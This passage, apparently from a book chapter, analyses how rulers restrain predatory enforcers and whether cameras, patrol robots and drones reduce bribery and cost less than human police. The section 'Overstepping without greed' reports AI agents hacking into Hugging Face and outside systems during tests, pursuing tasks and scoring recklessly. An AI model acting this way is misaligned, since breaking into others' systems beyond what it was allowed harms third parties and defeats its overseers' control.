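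When the ruler watches for bribes, officials spend a share θ of their bribes on hiding them. Monitoring closely enough to produce a given θ costs the ruler A/(1 − θ), where A is higher if the police and courts are inefficient. Making officials spend half their bribes on concealment costs 2A, and making them spend nine tenths costs 10A. If A is too high, the ruler does best not to monitor at all, since weak monitoring only makes officials waste money on secrecy. If A is low enough, the ruler monitors closely and may also allow a limited amount of embezzlement, which officials caught taking bribes lose the chance to do, along with their salary.

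Fan and colleagues illustrate this by simulating two cases. In one, the ruler stops embezzlement but not bribery. In the other, bribery stops because the ruler allows some embezzlement.

| | Bribery only | Embezzlement only |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Bribe | 0.40 | 0 |
| Share of firms that open | 40% | 83% |
| Firms' total profit | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Ruler's benefit | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The ruler is better off overall even though officials embezzle about half of all tax revenue and each stolen dollar costs the ruler $1.40, including the embarrassment. The exact results depend on the numbers chosen, especially the assumption that monitoring bribes is very cheap.

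Fan and colleagues had China in mind. A Chinese newspaper estimated that officials spent 1.07 trillion yuan of public money in 2006 on things like banquets, cars and travel, more than 5 percent of GDP. Officials faced stricter punishment for taking bribes than for such spending, and an official who borrowed public funds and returned them within three months had not broken the law. This fits the model, but it could also mean that leaders protected a privilege they enjoyed. Fan and colleagues admit that it is hard to learn the reasoning of leaders in such a closed government.

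The same reasoning might explain why some rulers tolerate ghost soldiers. Suppose a colonel could make $5,000 a month from illegal roadblocks and p is 0.5. By the single-month formula, the job must be worth $5,000 a month more than the colonel's next best one. Pocketing the pay of 50 ghost soldiers, at $100 a month each, would provide that without a public raise. Stolen money also replaces pay under a capitulation wage, but a ruler who sets one has given up on stopping bribery, whereas this arrangement is meant to stop the roadblocks.

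Tolerating a colonel's theft to keep his men in order works only if the ruler actually dismisses colonels whose men rob travelers, and if the colonel steals from the treasury rather than from his troops. Congo's commanders stole from both, which gave them more to lose if they were dismissed but left their soldiers with less to lose.

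## What predation remains when machines do the enforcing

A speed camera photographs a car's number plate, a computer looks up the owner, and the owner gets a bill for the fine. The driver never meets an officer who might prefer a bribe. Many places already use cameras for work that traffic police used to do, so cameras are the best available test of whether predation ends when the enforcer is a machine that has no motives of its own.

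Researchers know much more about how cameras affect driving than about how they affect bribery. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025) examined New York City's program with the same difference-in-differences method that Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang used to study Ghana's police. In the first seven months of operation, collisions within 900 feet of intersections with cameras fell by about 30 percent and injuries by about 16 percent, according to Rutgers University's *Study*. There seems to be no study of similar quality on whether cameras reduce bribes.

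Rwanda has the most useful survey record. It introduced automatic speeding fines in about 2019 (Nsimenta 2025, *Russian Firm Takes 80% of EPS Fines as Taxpayer Gets Just 15%*). U4 reports that Transparency International estimated the likelihood of bribery in dealings with the traffic police at 9 percent in 2016, 11 percent in 2017 and 15 percent in 2018. The figure was 12.7 percent in 2020 (Maniraguha 2021, *Rwanda Bribe Index reports that 19% of Rwandans offered or asked for*). It was 6.2 percent by 2025, but that figure covers the whole national police (Transparency International Rwanda, *TI-Rwanda launches Rwanda Bribery Index (RBI) 2025*).

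Even if the last two figures were comparable, cameras could not explain all of the drop. Between 2020 and 2025 the police figure fell by 51 percent, but the figure for private companies, which cameras don't monitor, also fell by 31 percent, and the national figure by 34 percent. The pandemic had also pushed bribery up in 2020. Fewer Rwandans encountered bribery in 2025 than a year earlier, but those who paid seem to have paid more, according to KT Press' *Bribery index shows fewer cases but higher payoffs* (2025).

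Official fines are another indirect clue. After Kyrgyzstan launched a camera system called Safe City, police drew up fines worth 20.2 million soms, compared with about 3.5 million a month before, although recorded violations had fallen by 37.5 percent (24.kg's *Number of fines for traffic rules violations increased almost 6 times*). Some of the extra money may be what officers used to pocket. But cameras also catch drivers whom no officer would have stopped, so the increase doesn't show how much bribery there was before.

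Cameras also work only where they are installed. The Central Asian news service CABAR cites police statistics showing that violations in Bishkek, the Kyrgyz capital, fell by half at intersections with Safe City cameras but stayed the same elsewhere. Officers who want bribes can move to roads without cameras.

### What the remaining checkpoints charge

If a ruler automates only some checkpoints, the soldiers and police at the others may demand larger payments. Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, measured this in the Indonesian province of Aceh. After a peace agreement ended a 30-year civil war there in August 2005, the government withdrew 31,690 of its 55,480 soldiers and police. Surveyors rode with truck drivers on 304 trips between Aceh and the neighboring province of North Sumatra and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments.

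On the western route, the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell from about 31 per trip in the first two months of the survey to 2.5 in the last two. No troops left North Sumatra, which kept about 12 checkpoints, but the average payment there rose by 0.55 to 0.79 percent, depending on the estimation method, for each 1 percent drop in the expected number of checkpoints on the route.

Drivers had reported about 90 stops on the two routes before the withdrawal, and the surveyors counted 18 afterward. Using the lowest estimate, Olken and Barron calculate that this 80 percent cut in checkpoints reduced payments by only 51 percent, because drivers paid about 2.4 times as much at each remaining checkpoint. With the highest estimate, payments would have fallen by about 29 percent.

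When machines replace some of the extorting checkpoints, the rest can charge more, because all the tolls come out of the same trip. Suppose 100 truckers would make a trip with no tolls, and each dollar added to the total toll deters one of them. If n checkpoints set their tolls separately, each makes the most money by charging 100/(n + 1) dollars. Four checkpoints then charge $20 each, or $80 in total, and only 20 trucks travel. If machines replace three of them and take nothing, the last one charges $50, so removing three quarters of the extortionists lowers the total toll by only 37.5 percent.

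Automating some checkpoints would save drivers nothing if one commander set all the prices, as the station commanders in Kinshasa did with their quotas. The commander would charge $50 in total whether there were four checkpoints or one. Most of Olken and Barron's estimates don't rule out a single price-setter for the whole route, but a comparison between districts within Aceh suggests that the checkpoints set prices separately.

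The evidence from Aceh is only an analogy for automation, since the soldiers there left and no machines took their place. Cameras that charge official fines would leave drivers with less money for the remaining officers to take. The surveyors could ride only with trucking firms that agreed to help, and recovery from the 2004 tsunami may have affected prices.

The Aceh data show another limit of cameras. Officers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 payments at checkpoints. Drivers usually handed over money or cigarettes without discussion, and paid about 17 percent more if an officer had a gun in view. A camera can replace an officer who takes bribes from speeding drivers, but these officers weren't looking for violations. This kind of extortion stops only if the ruler also removes the armed men from the road.

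### Uganda's contractor

In July 2021 Uganda signed a ten-year agreement with a Russian company, Joint Stock Company Global Security, for a system to track vehicles and fine drivers automatically. Nsimenta reports that the company was to receive 80 percent of a projected $510 million in fines, or about $408 million. The government would get 15 percent and a state-owned corporation 5 percent. The government would get no share of a further $486 million from services such as number plates. If the company kept all of that, it would receive about 90 percent of the combined revenue.

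The revenue projection assumed that each motorist would commit at least four traffic offenses a year, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). A company on these terms earns less if drivers start to obey the law. Suppose a million motorists each commit four offenses a year and pay $10 for each one. The company's share of the $40 million in fines would be $32 million. If its cameras cut offenses by half, as cameras at Bishkek's intersections did, its share would fall to $16 million. The company would earn more if speed limits were easy to break and signs were hard to see.

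The government suspended the scheme in June 2025, after protests over high fines, a 72-hour payment deadline and a speed limit of 30 kilometers an hour in built-up areas. There is no evidence that the company chose these rules, but it stood to gain from all of them. The highest fine was 600,000 shillings, while Rwanda charges the equivalent of about 80,000 for speeding. Nsimenta writes that no private firm profits from Rwanda's fines and that Rwandan police get no commission.

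The contractor's share does not count as predation here, because the government agreed to it. The arrangement resembles Roman tax farming, since the company was supposed to invest first and then recover its money from the public. Knowingly fining innocent drivers to make more money would be predation.

A parliamentary inquiry heard in October 2026 that the company had promised 350 cameras, had installed none and was relying on existing police cameras. The committee's chair said officials had misused presidential directives to get around the law. Ochwo (2026) reports in *Russian firm JSC tables agreement for digital number plates* that the company gave Parliament documents to show that the agreement had met all legal requirements. A senior official in the president's office said a new system was bound to have problems.

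Paying the contractor a fixed fee would remove its reason to want more offenses, but the government may still want them for the revenue. Tajikistan borrowed $20.9 million from a Chinese state bank for cameras in its capital and reportedly planned to repay the loan from drivers' fines over 20 years (Asia-Plus, 2014), so repayment would depend on drivers continuing to break the law.

Ugandan police kept issuing tickets under the scheme after the suspension by typing in plate numbers by hand. Some motorists said that officers at checkpoints asked for bribes of 20,000 to 50,000 shillings and ticketed anyone who refused, according to The Observer's *Police admit traffic system issues fines to wrong vehicles* (2026). If this is true, the system has made extortion easier. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that framing an innocent person takes an enforcer no effort, and issuing a false electronic ticket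 takes almost none. Suppose a false ticket costs 200,000 shillings and the driver has an even chance of getting it canceled. Refusing the bribe then costs 100,000 on average, so even an innocent driver saves money by paying 50,000.

Despite all this, a network of professional drivers asked the government in November 2026 to bring the cameras back, with transparent procedures. They wanted safer roads, according to another allAfrica report, *Uganda* (2026). Road crashes killed 5,383 people in 2025, and one official estimates that Uganda has at most 2,000 traffic officers.

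### Chicago's red-light cameras

Bribes can also shift from officers on the street to the officials who buy the machines. In 2003 John Bills, an assistant transportation commissioner in Chicago, sat on the committee that recommended Redflex to install red-light cameras. Over about eight years he used his influence to expand the company's business, and Redflex gave him cash, meals, golf outings and hotel rooms in return, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former City of Chicago Transportation Official Sentenced to Ten Years for Corruption*. Redflex also hired a friend of Bills as a contractor and paid the friend a bonus as the city added cameras. The friend testified that he often put this money in envelopes and handed it to Bills in restaurants.

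Burton, in *Red-Light Camera Company to Pay $20 Million Settlement to City of Chicago*, reports that Bills received $2,000 for each of 384 cameras, which would come to $768,000. Fox 32 Chicago's *Former City Hall insider gets 10 years in red-light camera scam* puts the money passed through the friend at $560,000 and the contracts at $131 million. By either figure, the bribes were less than 1 percent of what the city agreed to pay. An official who earns money from each new camera has a reason to approve cameras the city doesn't need, even if they all work perfectly.

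No driver had to hand money to anyone, so no driver could have reported the scheme. It began to collapse in 2012, when the *Chicago Tribune* started publishing stories about Bills and the company, according to Governing. It had lasted about nine years in a city with a free press and federal investigators. p is probably much lower where a ruler controls both newspapers and courts.

But the case is also encouraging, because investigators needed to convict only a few people and the company had money that a court could reach. Redflex agreed to pay the city $20 million in 2017. In the Congolese cases described earlier, by contrast, few of the looters stood trial.

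### People who can change the record

Automatic systems make mistakes, so someone has to be able to cancel fines. Ugandan police admitted that officers sometimes mistype a plate number and fine the wrong car, and told drivers to take complaints to Room 72 at traffic police headquarters. One Toyota driver received a fine with a photograph of a Nissan with the same plate number. A typing error can't explain that, but perhaps someone had copied the plate to avoid fines.

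A clerk who can cancel a wrong fine can also sell cancellations. Suppose 1,000 roadside officers could each take $200 a month in bribes, and a camera system replaces them with 20 clerks who could each make $4,000 a month. If p is 0.5, the single-month formula gives a premium equal to the bribe. Keeping the clerks honest then costs $80,000 a month, compared with $200,000 for the officers, but each clerk needs a premium 20 times as large, which other state employees would probably resent. The calculation also leaves out technicians who could delete photographs or change the speed that triggers a camera.

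Lithuania's anti-corruption agency, the STT, looked for corruption risks in how police handled fines from fixed speed cameras. Its *Išvada dėl korupcijos rizikos analizės Policijos departamento prie Vidaus reikalų ministerijos* (2019) found that the police had not clearly divided the work between their offices and needed better internal controls. These weaknesses create opportunities for corruption but don't prove that anyone took a bribe.

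Madagascar's main port provides stronger evidence, although it concerns customs rather than traffic. Official rules assign each import declaration to an inspector at random so that importers' brokers can't pick a friendly one. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2020), in *Technology (Ab)use and Corruption in Customs*, looked for brokers and inspectors who were paired more often than chance would explain. With ten inspectors, for example, a broker with 100 declarations should get each of them about ten times. If one inspector handles 40, somebody has almost certainly interfered with the assignment.

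Customs declarations that were not randomly assigned to inspectors carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. Taxes on these declarations would have been 27 percent higher if no one had manipulated the assignments. When an outside party took over the assignments, the people involved found another way to manipulate them. The published version, *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023), puts the loss at about 3 percent of all taxes collected, with most of it due to a few inspectors and brokers.

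The insiders got around the system but were detected through its records. A similar check could show which clerks cancel unusually many fines, or always cancel them for the same drivers. Automation can raise p considerably if someone outside the office sees the data and the ruler is willing to act on it.

### Overstepping without greed

A machine can also harm people when nobody profits. In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

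Another developer, Anthropic, disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

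These were hacking tests, so we can't infer from them how often an automated police system would overstep. They do show that an agent can invade someone else's property without seeking money, because doing so helps with an assigned task. An agent told to recover unpaid fines might likewise empty the wrong person's bank account.

Much depends on how the system's designers count mistakes. Suppose a program scores $50 for each correct fine and loses L dollars for each wrongful one. If it is fairly sure that a driver is guilty, with probability g, issuing the fine raises its expected score when

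50g > (1 − g)L

L is the loss the program counts when it fines an innocent person. If its designers set L at zero, the program gains by fining everyone who might be guilty. For it to fine only people who are at least 95 percent likely to be guilty, L has to be $950, or 19 times the $50 fine. A contractor paid for each fine has little reason to set L that high, and a ruler who is short of money may not insist on it.

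### Whether anyone can punish a machine

Dismissal and prison deter only someone with something to lose, so they cannot deter a camera. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, extends this argument to AI systems that learn and act on their own, which he says sanctions can neither motivate nor affect. He thinks calling their conduct legal or illegal is a category mistake because they are not legal persons. He expects dictatorships to have as much trouble controlling these systems as democracies do.

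When a machine does harm, courts can punish its owner. The law already holds people responsible for harm done by things that can't themselves be punished, such as a dog or a badly maintained boiler, and the Redflex case shows that executives and companies can be held accountable. Veitch's argument is strongest for software that runs on a decentralized network and controls its own money, because there may be no owner the courts can reach. But a ruler's cameras and drones need electricity, repairs and someone to give them targets, so investigators can find the people in charge.

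Finding them may not settle who is to blame. The contractor can say it followed the government's specifications, the government can say it relied on the contractor, and the programmers can say nobody could have predicted what the system would do. Making the owner liable for all harm, whether or not anyone was careless, would avoid this argument. But when the owner is the state, it may refuse to pay, as Congo has done with most of the damages its military courts awarded.

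Engineers can also correct the machine itself. Developers train AI systems with rewards and penalties, which can change how a system behaves, so Veitch's claim that such systems can't be motivated is too strong for the training stage. But this is repair rather than deterrence, because someone has to notice the fault first. A correction can reach every copy of a program at once, though a new fault can spread just as quickly. A court-martial may frighten only the soldiers who hear about it.

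### Orders that nobody refuses

Automated enforcers may also obey too well. Soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot at a crowd, and they sometimes warn the people they have orders to arrest. A ruler who depends on soldiers therefore has to consider what they will put up with, while a ruler with automated enforcers needs the consent of fewer people.

Suppose an illegal operation takes 100 soldiers, and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all go along is about 13 percent. If three operators can do the same work with machines, that chance rises to about 94 percent. Real soldiers influence each other, so the first figure is probably too low, but a plan that needs fewer people is still easier to carry out and keep secret.

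Uganda's vehicle-tracking plan began as a response to murders of prominent people by unidentified gunmen on motorcycles, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2023). A critic quoted in ADF Magazine's *Ugandans fear Russian traffic monitoring system is a tool for spying* (2025) asked what would stop anyone from using the data against opposition figures. An investigation featured by the Pulitzer Center describes the plan's digital plates as central to a large state surveillance system. Police could use the same records that help them find a murderer's motorcycle to identify who attended an opposition meeting, without sending an officer to follow anyone.

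*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in different countries, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. It found that systems run by executive authorities, especially in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight. Oversight also failed where several companies and agencies shared a system, because responsibility was divided among them. The study chose cases with enough public documentation, so its six systems can't show how common these problems are.

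An automated system might carry out a ruler's worst orders exactly and also do damage the ruler never wanted. Which danger is greater depends on how reliable the system is, since better engineering reduces accidents but makes the system more useful to a ruler who wants to terrorize people.

Soldiers who can refuse orders to harm civilians can also disobey orders not to rob them. The mutineers who plundered Antwerp had been refusing orders for months. With automated enforcers, a ruler could keep some of the protection that refusal gives civilians by requiring a person to approve each arrest or use of force. But Sania and colleagues found that users often failed to follow such procedures, so the human oversight had no effect.

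## The price of automated enforcers set against the price of restraint

A ruler who uses an automated enforcer has to buy, power, repair and guard it. If the ruler wants a person to approve each arrest, that person's wages add to the cost. The machine is cheaper than human enforcers only if it replaces enough of them for the savings to exceed these costs.

Let n be the number of enforcers one machine must replace for the yearly costs to be equal. Then

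n = (K/Y + U + O + D + H) / (12w + S + C + R)

The top of the fraction is the yearly cost of a machine. K is its price, including a share of development and testing, and Y is the number of years it lasts. U is upkeep (repairs, power, communications and software updates), O is the cost of operators, D is protection against attack and hacking, and H is the harm its faults are likely to do in a year. The bottom is the yearly cost of one human enforcer, which is twelve months of the wage w, including the premium for honesty, plus supervision (S), courts and prisons (C) and residual predation (R). Civilians bear most of H and R, so a ruler who looks only at the treasury will leave both out.

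Suppose a machine costs $75,000, lasts five years and needs $15,000 of upkeep a year, for a total of $30,000 a year. The table compares it with the enforcers from the earlier examples, who could earn $100 a month elsewhere and steal $200. For the enforcers, the table counts only wages, using the premium for someone who thinks one month ahead.

| Detection probability (p) | Yearly pay per enforcer | Enforcers the machine must replace | Premium included in that pay | Enforcers to replace if only the premium counts |
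|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $1,800 | 17 | $600 | 50 |
| 0.5 | $3,600 | 8 | $2,400 | 13 |
| 0.2 | $10,800 | 3 | $9,600 | 3 |

It is more plausible that one machine could replace seventeen people because machines can work nights. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes four people working 42 hours each. A checkpoint that always has four soldiers on duty therefore needs 16 soldiers.

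The bottom row overstates the machine's advantage, because a ruler has cheaper options than paying $900 a month to someone who could earn $100 elsewhere. In the peacetime budget given earlier, inspectors, courts and prisons cost about $134 per enforcer a year. If spending about that much raised p from 0.2 to 0.5, it would save $7,200 a year in pay per enforcer, and the machine would have to replace eight people instead of three.

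### Patrol robots and police drones

Dublin, Ohio, sent a robot covered in cameras to patrol a parking garage in July 2025. Vugrincic (2026), in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*, reports that the city paid $128,080 for two robots for one year, or $64,040 each. The second never went into service. The first worked for almost ten months without identifying a crime, issuing a ticket or helping with an arrest, and the city ended the program in May 2026. It expected a refund that would reduce its spending to $67,548. Police officers in Ohio earn between $59,000 and $77,000 a year, according to Tribune Chronicle's *Technology is only great when it works* (2026), so the robot cost about as much as an officer's annual pay. The city collected no other measures of the robot's performance, according to Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could'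 happen*, so nobody can tell whether it deterred any thieves.

Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary* includes a sales pitch for the same company's robots, which compares $1 to $11 an hour for a robot with up to $150 an hour for hiring an officer. Dublin's price, about $7 for every hour of the year, is within the robot range. But an officer on $68,000, the middle of the Ohio pay range, earns only about $31 an hour. The comparison also assumes that a robot's hour is worth as much as an officer's.

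Many other customers have stopped using such robots. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* reports evidence of at least 21 security robot deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which have ended. San Antonio's airport tested one robot for a month in 2024, then turned down a $21,000 one-year lease because the robot had trouble scanning badges, finding its way and responding to door alarms. The robot's maker, Knightscope, has since bought a company that supplies human guards.

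Police drones have been more useful. Orlando, Florida, approved $759,322 a year for 11 drones and nine rooftop docks, or about $69,000 per drone (DroneXL, 2026). The supplier replaces the drones every two and a half years and the docks every five. Santa Ana, California, will pay up to $682,900 over three years (City of Santa Ana staff report) for five drones (DroneDJ, *California city approves $683K drone program for police emergencies*), or about $45,500 per drone each year. A City of Fresno record lists one additional drone unit at $149,589 for four years, after a trade-in discount. Drones may also need equipment to keep them from hitting other aircraft. Cincinnati pays $250,000 a year for a radar that detects flying objects (DroneXL, 2025), or about $11,400 for each of the 22 drones it plans to have.

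The next table puts these prices into the formula. It leaves out operators, and the last column uses the Ohio salary of $68,000.

| Machine | Yearly cost | Enforcers to replace, p = 0.8 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 | Ohio police officers to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot, San Antonio offer | $21,000 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Drone, Fresno | $37,400 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Drone, Santa Ana | $45,500 | 25 | 13 | 4 | 0.7 |
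| Patrol robot, Dublin | $64,000 | 36 | 18 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Drone, Orlando | $69,000 | 38 | 19 | 6 | 1.0 |

At American wages, any of these machines would pay for itself, or very nearly, by replacing one officer. A ruler whose enforcers earn $300 a month would need each machine to replace between six and 19 of them. Automation is therefore a worse investment where labor is cheap, even if that labor is much less honest.

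### What the machines can do in place of a patrol

Drones can reach a scene quickly and observe it. In Orlando's seven-week trial, one drone arrived before patrol officers on 33 percent of calls. Oceanside, California, halved its response times for the most urgent calls during a trial, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). But a drone can't search a car, arrest anyone or take a statement, so it saves money mainly when it shows that no officer needs to go. To cover its cost, each Orlando drone has to save about six hours of officer time a day. It must also make up for its pilot's time, because the plan was for sworn officers with federal licenses to fly the drones (DroneXL, 2026).

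Walking robots mostly do jobs that are too dangerous for people. Seattle's police bomb squad bought a four-legged robot for $360,000 and plans to get a second, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026) reports that ICE, the American immigration agency, has a contract for the same model to search hazardous places such as border tunnels, and neither purchase replaces a patrol.

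Cameras at a roadblock could record number plates and charge an official toll, the part of the work that gives soldiers an excuse to demand money. But cameras couldn't search a truck for weapons or stop a driver who refuses to pay. A ruler who still needs armed men for those tasks has to keep paying to restrain them, and saves money only on the soldiers the cameras replace.

### Upkeep, crews and losses

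Armed forces have run unmanned systems for much longer than police have, and government auditors have studied what they cost. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, puts operation and support at about 70 percent of a weapon system's lifetime cost. That includes fuel, spare parts, repairs, contractors and crews. In the $75,000 example, upkeep is half the lifetime cost, and the machine costs $30,000 a year. At 70 percent, it would cost $50,000 a year. The share may be lower for a machine that lasts only five years, since many weapon systems stay in service for decades.

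Early estimates of upkeep can also be too low. The expected cost of supporting the US Army's Gray Eagle drone rose by 31 percent, or $4.6 billion, from a 2017 estimate. Some of the increase came from the Army's decision to support the drone for six more years. But crews and maintenance workers also became more expensive, and the old estimate had left out contractors' engineering work, including work on software.

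Software updates need people and money too. GAO examined a gun mount that a soldier operates from inside a vehicle. The mount isn't automated, but like a robot it needs software updates. In August 2024 the Army released an update that warns the operator to undo a lock before switching on the power, and gave units 120 days to install it. By July 2025 fewer than half of the mounts had it. Officials said there might have been too few people to install the update and too little money to ship the disks. The delay costs the Army up to $7.7 million a year in avoidable damage. If half of a ruler's armed robots missed a security update, hackers could learn the flaw from the update and use it against the robots that hadn't received it.

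Removing the crew from an aircraft saves less than the hourly running costs suggest. The Congressional Budget Office's 2021 study *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* compared the RQ-4, a large surveillance drone, with the P-8, a crewed patrol plane. The drone cost about $18,700 per flying hour to run and the plane $29,900, according to Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021). Including the purchase price cuts the saving from 38 percent to 17 percent, because the drones have shorter working lives. Accidents and attacks destroyed 23 RQ-4s per million flying hours, while the Navy had lost no P-8s.

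Lower costs may not reduce the total budget either. *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, by CSIS, a Washington research institute, found that remotely piloted aircraft had lower personnel costs per flying hour than crewed ones, but commanders wanted so many flights that total personnel did not fall. A ruler who can watch each road for less money may likewise decide to watch more roads.

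Ukraine has the most experience with ground robots. It ordered more than 22,000 in the first seven months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. Most of them carry supplies forward and wounded soldiers back. In one brigade, combat made up only 2 percent of ground-robot tasks (Bidochko 2026, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*). One exception was an armed robot that held a frontline position for 45 days under remote control (Amir 2026, *'Not 300 but almost'*). According to Small Wars Journal, a robot that did this kind of work, which would otherwise have taken infantry, cost $10,000 to $30,000. Policing a road is harder than holding a position, though, because most people on a road are traders and farmers, while anyone who approaches a frontline position is probably an enemy.

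These robots still need almost as many operators as there are machines. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator, and cites a manufacturer's estimate that no more than 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Keeping one operator on duty at all times takes four people working in shifts. If they earn the same wage as soldiers, the machine has to replace four more soldiers to cover their pay. A robot that replaces one soldier on duty but needs one operator on duty therefore saves no wages, though it can still be worth buying because it keeps a person out of danger.

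Automated enforcers also need mechanics. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that Ukrainian brigades have workshops of 10 to 12 people inside their unmanned systems battalions, and that a mobile repair vehicle with room for two technicians costs about $36,000.

The table shows how the result for the $75,000 machine changes under less favorable assumptions.

| Assumption | Enforcers to replace, p = 0.8 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 |
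|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 17 | 8 | 3 |
| Lasts 2.5 years, like Orlando's drones | 25 | 13 | 4 |
| Upkeep of $35,000 a year | 28 | 14 | 5 |
| One operator on duty at all times | 21 | 12 | 7 |
| All three changes | 40 | 22 | 10 |

Some costs hardly depend on how many machines a ruler has. The Pentagon set aside over $115 million for ground robots in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media. If a ruler spent that much on development and spread it over 1,000 machines lasting five years, it would add $23,000 a year to the cost of each machine, or $2,300 with 10,000 machines. Similarly, employing five security engineers at $50,000 a year each (invented figures) to protect against hacking would add $25,000 a year per machine in a fleet of ten, but $250 in a fleet of 1,000. A small state would therefore do better to buy a finished product, though it would then depend on the seller.

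War raises the cost of machines because the enemy destroys them. The trade site Robot Today estimates that a Ukrainian supply robot costs between $15,800 and $18,400 and survives seven or eight trips. At that rate, one trip a day would cost about $785,000 a year, the same as 218 of the example's enforcers would cost at p = 0.5. A manufacturer told an interviewer that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day. At $17,000 each, replacing them would cost $12 million to $31 million a year.

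Expensive drones are vulnerable too. The US Air Force had 182 Reapers, large armed drones, at the end of its 2025 financial year, and the fleet has since shrunk to about 135, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper*. Each Reaper costs an estimated $16 million to $28 million (Task & Purpose), so replacing the 47 lost would cost between $750 million and $1.3 billion. Enemy fire was a major cause of the losses, but an official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some Reapers had crashed after their communications link failed. Good maintenance doesn't prevent every accident either. A US Air Force investigation describes a $23.6 million Reaper whose new engine failed on the first flight after mechanics fitted it.

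A ruler can pay to protect the machines. CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that defending one American military base against small drones would cost $74 million to set up and $5 million a year to support, with equipment that lasts four or five years. That comes to roughly $20 million to $24 million a year, enough to pay at least 5,500 of the example's enforcers at p = 0.5. A poorer ruler would buy a simpler defense, but rebels who can get small drones could then destroy a depot full of robots fairly cheaply.

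### Saving on wages and saving on restraint

A machine can save a ruler both the ordinary wages of the people it replaces, which the ruler would owe even if they were all honest, and the cost of keeping them from looting and extorting. The earlier budget for 100,000 enforcers separates these two savings. It assumes that enforcers expect to serve for 50 months in peacetime, when p is 0.5, and for five months in war, when p is 0.2.

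| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wage per enforcer, per year | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Restraint per enforcer, per year | $207 | $2,116 |
| Enforcers a $30,000 machine must replace, counting both | 21 | 9 |
| Enforcers it must replace, counting only restraint | 145 | 14 |

In peacetime, a ruler who wanted machines only to avoid paying for restraint would need each one to replace 145 people to break even, because restraint costs so little when enforcers have secure careers and a reasonable chance of getting caught. The case for machines then depends almost entirely on saving ordinary wages, as it would in a factory.

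The case for machines looks much better in war, but only if they survive. If the $75,000 machine lasted one year instead of five, it would cost $90,000 a year and have to replace 27 people, more than in peacetime. It would have to last about 16 months to be as good an investment in war as in peace. Ukraine's supply robots last seven or eight trips each, which usually takes far less than 16 months.

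In rich countries it is harder to tell how much of an officer's pay is a premium for honesty. Security guards in the United States earn about $40,000 a year. If guarding is the next best job for an Ohio officer on $68,000, the premium is at most $28,000, and probably much less, because police work requires more training and carries more risk. Even at the full $28,000, Dublin's robot would have to replace more than two officers to pay for itself through savings on the premium alone.

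Machines could also make it cheaper to restrain the human enforcers who remain. In a 2024 model, the Ukrainian General Staff estimated that ground robots could reduce personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30 percent. The Modern War Institute presents this as a result already achieved, but Bidochko describes it as a projection. If losses fell by the full 30 percent, and soldiers left only because of death or injury, their expected service in the war example would rise from five months to about seven, and the necessary premium would fall from $160 to $112 a month. A $30,000 machine that protected about 52 soldiers would then pay for itself through lower premiums, without replacing any of them.

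Announcing that machines will replace the police can also raise the price of restraint, because officers who expect to lose their jobs soon have less to lose by taking bribes. In the peacetime example, cutting expected service from 50 months to ten raises the necessary premium from $4 a month to $20, or from $4.8 million to $24 million a year for the whole force. If the ruler doesn't pay it, officers have good reason to take all the bribes they can before they go, much as the FDLR's fighters pillaged villages they no longer expected to tax. Once the officers are dismissed, the ruler also has to deal with thousands of unemployed people who know how to use guns.

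### The states with the most to gain

Replacing human enforcers with machines saves a ruler only the money that would otherwise have been spent on them. Where soldiers receive no wages and live off roadblocks, replacing them saves the treasury nothing, so no machine can pay for itself. According to the formula, machines should save the most where p is lowest, because honest human enforcers are most expensive there, but this holds only if the ruler would otherwise have paid for them.

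South Sudan's official salaries would be very low even if they were paid on time. Based on the 2015 payroll, its salary budget is about $300 a year per person, so a $30,000 machine would have to replace almost 100 people for a year to save its price in salaries. In Congo, soldiers' official pay has averaged $200 to $400 a month since the 2025 raise, so the machine would have to replace six to 13 soldiers.

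Civilians would gain much more than the treasury. An unpaid soldier who takes $200 a month costs them $2,400 a year, so a $30,000 machine that removed 13 such soldiers from a road would save the road's users more than its price in a year. But they have no way to buy one, and the ruler who could doesn't bear their losses.

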